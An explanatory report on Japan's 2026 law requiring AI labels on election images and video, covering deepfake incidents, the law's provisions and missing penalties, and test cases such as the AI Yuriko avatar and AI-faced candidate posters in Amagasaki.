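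The other video was a doctored party election broadcast in which the co-leaders of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, suddenly push over their desk and dance with fans in their hands. J-CAST reports that it got more than a million views on X in a day. AI CERTS's *Japan's AI Slop Battle Against Election Fake News* dates the post to 30 January and says it had 1.6 million views before it was removed within 24 hours. AI CERTS sells professional certificates, and a disclaimer on the page warns that some of its content may be AI-generated. The article credits the removal first to "authorities" and later to X, which is more likely because X runs the site.

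According to the same page, Professor Harumichi Yuasa said that the Public Offices Election Act did not address altered online broadcasts. The attribution is weak because the page paraphrases him without identifying an interview or article. The legal point is largely right, since the Act had no rule on AI-made images at the time. But the Act already had a general offence of publishing falsehoods about candidates, which could apply to a fake video.

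The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* describes another example, a YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics, which had nearly six million views. It also reports that the chatbot Grok wrongly identified a candidate's genuine footage of a large rally crowd as AI-generated. Candidates can therefore be harmed when people disbelieve real videos as well as when they believe fake ones.

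### From cross-party agreement to law

Japanese politicians had been discussing online falsehoods since well before February. 竜門 (2026), in the *Kobe Shimbun* report *選挙SNS法案13日成立へ*, traces the debate to Hyogo's 2024 governor election, among other events. *Japan Tightens Social Media Rules For Elections* (2026), an AFP story on Channels Television, also mentions allegations that people used AI content to smear candidates in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's 2025 leadership contest. Neither report mentions AI Yuriko, and there is no sign that lawmakers had official avatars in mind.

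On 27 May 2026, ruling and opposition parties agreed to require labels on AI-made campaign images and videos that people might mistake for real ones. They had not yet decided whether to punish offenders, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections*.

The parties settled on a bill on 23 June, and the lower house approved it on 26 June, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bills to Regulate Social Media in Elections*. An upper house committee approved it on 10 July and the full upper house on 13 July. The sponsors were the Liberal Democratic Party, its coalition partner the Japan Innovation Party, and four opposition parties, according to *Japan OKs rules on social media in elections to maintain fairness*, a Japan Today report republished by ANKASAM. The law set no penalties for the new duties and left the shouting problem for further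 study.

### What the law requires

The 2026 labelling law amends the Public Offices Election Act and a separate law on online platforms. Its central provision is a new Article 142-5 of the election act, which requires anyone who distributes certain election material online to make sure viewers can see on their screens that its images or video were made or altered with AI.

The duty falls on whoever distributes the material, even if someone else made it. A person who uploads an unlabelled copy of the video of the elderly women therefore can't rely on the original's label. The wording doesn't make clear whether using X's repost button also counts as distribution.

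The rule covers two kinds of material:

- Anything used for election campaigning, as opposed to ordinary political activity. No dates are attached to this category.
- Anything used to stop a candidate from being elected, if someone distributes it between the first day of the official campaign period and election day.

The labelling rule exempts alterations that are minor by ordinary social standards and images with no risk of being mistaken for something actually filmed. The Internal Affairs Ministry's one-page summary gives illustrations and animation as examples of the second exemption, so AI Anno's anime-style character on YouTube would almost certainly have needed no label.

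Article 142-5 would not have covered the cloned voice on Anno's phone line either, because it applies only to images and video. That is a sizeable gap, since fake audio of a candidate can be just as misleading as fake video. If someone dubbed a cloned voice over genuine footage, a court would have to decide whether changing the sound altered the video.

The election act also gains a general rule that people who use the internet in connection with an election must not harm its fairness by publishing false or distorted facts about a candidate. The new rule applies to ordinary text as well as AI content, labelled or not. It is firmer than the existing rule on abuse, under which users must only *endeavour* to use the internet properly.

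The text of the law gives large platforms a different duty, which is to take "necessary measures", suited to the type of service, to reduce the harmful effects of false information. AFP's summary suggests instead that the law forbids them from spreading it. The platforms must report once a year on their measures, including their own assessment of them. The internal affairs minister sets guidelines.

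The ministry published draft guidelines on 23 October and took comments until 24 November. The recommended measures include cutting off advertising income and putting warnings on AI images (春夏冬, 2026, *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案*). Cutting off income could help against channels that publish political videos mainly for money, but it would do little about someone who wants a particular party to win. Warnings depend on the platform recognising AI images correctly, and Grok's mistake about the rally shows how an error could hurt an honest candidate.

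The law takes effect on 1 March 2027 and applies to elections whose official campaign period begins on or after that date. The first major elections it covers will be the unified local elections, which are nationwide votes for governors, mayors and assemblies. Prefectures and the largest cities vote on 11 April and other municipalities on 25 April, according to 日本時事新聞's *統一地方選の期日特例法が成立 4月11日・25日投票に* (2026).

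### What carries a penalty

There is no penalty for leaving out an AI label or breaking the new general rule on falsehoods, or for platforms that do too little to reduce harm. The ministry's comparison of the old and new wording shows that the law removed penalties from the election act and added none.

The removed penalties concerned email. Until now, only parties and candidates could send campaign emails, and they needed the recipient's agreement. The new law lets ordinary voters send them too, as 日本時事新聞's *一般の有権者もメールで選挙運動が可能に* (2026) explains, and it removes the old email offences along with the restrictions. One offence was sending emails against a candidate during the official campaign period without giving the sender's name and address, punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen. The new AI labelling rule carries neither penalty for posting a realistic fake of a candidate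 without a label.

Lawmakers also left out a milder way to enforce the label. The platform law already protects a company from damages claims if it removes a campaign-period post that a candidate calls defamatory and whose author has given no contact details. The 2026 law updated the references in that provision but did not make a missing AI label grounds for the same protection. A platform that removes an unlabelled video may still be protected on other grounds.

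The annual reports may be easier to enforce because they are added to the platform law's existing list of required disclosures, which the minister can already order companies to publish. A company could still truthfully report that it had done very little.

The older offence of publishing falsehoods, under Article 235 of the election act, remains in force. Someone who spreads false or distorted facts about a candidate to prevent their election faces up to four years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. Someone who tries to get a candidate elected with false information faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, but only if the falsehood concerns particular subjects, such as the candidate's career, party membership or endorsements. In a flyer on the 2025 poster rules, the Internal Affairs Ministry also reminds voters that publishing falsehoods can be a crime.

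The dancing video would be hard to prosecute under Article 235. Noda and Saito never danced in their broadcast, so the video was false, but a prosecutor would have to prove that whoever posted it wanted to stop them or their colleagues from being elected. Someone who posted it as a joke could deny that. The women's video presented invented women as Takaichi's supporters, but it didn't obviously misstate anything about Takaichi herself. Article 235 covers false claims about a person's support for a candidate, though it is unclear whether support from unnamed, invented women would count.

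The new label rule is similarly hard to apply to the dancing video. Anyone who distributed the video during the official campaign period would have had to label it if its purpose was to defeat the two leaders, but it may not have been election material at all if it was only meant to amuse people. The rule applies more easily to the women's video, which looks like an appeal to support Takaichi during a campaign.

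### The argument over a duty without penalties

Yoshimasa Hayashi, the internal affairs minister, called the new rules "extremely important" for fair elections, according to Channels Television. Officials told reporters that they had to balance fairness against free speech. A label restricts speech fairly lightly, because a campaign can still publish an AI video, including a satirical or hostile one, as long as viewers can tell how it was made.

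Leaving out penalties protects speech further. If the law had penalties, police would have to interpret its vague terms, such as a "minor" alteration or "distorted" facts, during campaigns that can last less than two weeks. A voter who feared a fine might delete a legitimate criticism, and the election would be over before a court cleared it.

A duty without a penalty can also work on people with a reputation to lose. The law is likely to work best on them, though they were already the least likely to deceive voters. Koike's account labelled its first AI video in 2024, when no such rule existed, and rivals could easily criticize a party that ignored the rule in 2027. But the February videos show the weakness of relying on reputation. According to AI CERTS, an anonymous account posted the video of the dancing leaders. Whoever copied the women's video without its label is even less likely to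 worry about a duty that nobody can enforce against them.

Before the law passed, Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University who sits on a ministry study group, called in J-CAST News' *「選管、警察や事業者などが連携する枠組みが必要」* (2026) for a framework in which election commissions, the police and platforms work together, because people outside a constituency can now interfere in its election. The introduction to the interview describes the bill as basically having no penalties and leaving matters to the companies. Kawamura's suggestion seems more useful than a small fine on its own, since a fine issued months later won't help a local election office that spots a fake on the Friday before a Sunday vote and needs a quick answer from the platform.

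The business newspaper *Nikkei* suggested that Japan may have left out penalties to avoid the kind of friction that arose between the United States and the European Union after fines under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Channels Television. This is plausible for platforms, since most of those that matter in Japanese elections are American. But fining a Japanese voter for posting an unlabelled video would be unlikely to upset the US government, so the lack of penalties for users probably has more to do with free speech.

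### Applying the law to AI Yuriko

If the 2026 law had been in force when Koike launched AI Yuriko News in June 2024, the exemption for obviously artificial images would probably not have applied. The avatar had visible flaws, but the test is only whether there is a risk of confusion.

Koike's side could have replied that nobody would mistake a newsreader called AI Yuriko for the governor. The law doesn't settle whether the name and other surrounding text count in judging the risk of confusion. The ministry's examples, illustrations and animation, suggest that the image itself has to look artificial. That reading also makes more sense, because otherwise a label could remove the risk of confusion and, with it, the duty to label.

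The posts may already have had a sufficient label. The law requires the AI notice to appear "correctly" on the viewer's screen, but doesn't specify its size, wording or position. The election act uses the same language for contact details on campaign posts, and in practice an X account name outside the video can satisfy that requirement. So the sentence beside the first episode identifying it as AI-generated would probably have been enough too.

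Episodes 02 and 04 are less certain, because their posts lacked that sentence and gave only the avatar's name. An official might accept the name as enough, but a strict one could object that it identifies a character without explaining how the footage was made.

Timing is the biggest obstacle to applying the law, because the first episodes appeared before the official campaign period. If they counted as political activity rather than campaign material, they would have needed no AI label, however realistic they were. If they counted as campaign material, the label rule would have applied, since it covers such material whenever it is published. But Koike's side would then have faced the much more serious problem of having campaigned early, which is an offence.

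So the law would have had little practical effect on AI Yuriko during the only days when new episodes are known to have appeared. The same video posted on 20 June as part of an appeal for votes would clearly have needed a label. It is unsettled whether an old episode left on Koike's account after that date would have needed one. That might depend on whether she reposted it or linked to it in a campaign message.

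The new general rule on falsehoods has a similar limit. It protects the fairness of elections from false claims about "candidates", while the same law's section on disrupted speeches expressly includes people who intend to become candidates. Read literally, the rule on falsehoods wouldn't have covered a false claim about Koike on 13 June 2024, when she had announced her bid but had not yet filed. Article 235 does cover prospective candidates. On 6 November 2026, an upper house committee discussed how to handle online falsehoods before elections, according to 日本時事新聞.

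### The Amagasaki posters

Twelve people competed for one council seat in a by-election in Amagasaki, Hyogo Prefecture, on 15 November 2026. At least four had posters with what appeared to be AI-generated faces, according to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*. Some posters showed men with tattooed arms, and others showed handsome older men with simple slogans. An election official who had met one of the candidates, Hiroyoshi Hara, said he looked completely different from the man on his poster.

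The city's election commission found no legal grounds to remove the posters. Lawmakers had tightened the poster rules after the 2024 Tokyo election, when some poster boards displayed sexually explicit images. The new rules, in force since May 2025, require posters to show the candidate's name clearly and forbid content that damages other people's reputations or offends public morals. They don't require posters to show the candidate's face. An official told reporters that the commission couldn't order a poster's removal just because its image was misleading.

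All four candidates were connected to Hikoharu Konishi, a former member of the prefectural assembly who has stood in many local elections. Konishi acknowledged that they had used artificial images. Konishi or a secretary had filed their papers, and reporters couldn't find the candidates in the city or reach them by phone. Candidates could each receive up to about 610,000 yen in public funding for posters, subject to conditions. This led to speculation that the aim was to claim the money, but News On Japan reports no proof of that.

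Even if the new law had already been in force, it would not have required an AI label on the printed posters on street boards, because it covers only material that people view on their own devices. The label rule could apply if a candidate posts a picture of the same poster on X during the campaign and the face could be mistaken for a photograph. At least one Amagasaki resident thought the posters were obviously made with AI.

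An AI label also wouldn't have shown voters what Hara looked like. AI Yuriko at least had the candidate's face. A rule aimed at the Amagasaki posters would have to require a recognisable likeness of the candidate while allowing ordinary retouching. A local poster company told News On Japan, for example, that it uses AI to remove reflections from candidates' glasses.
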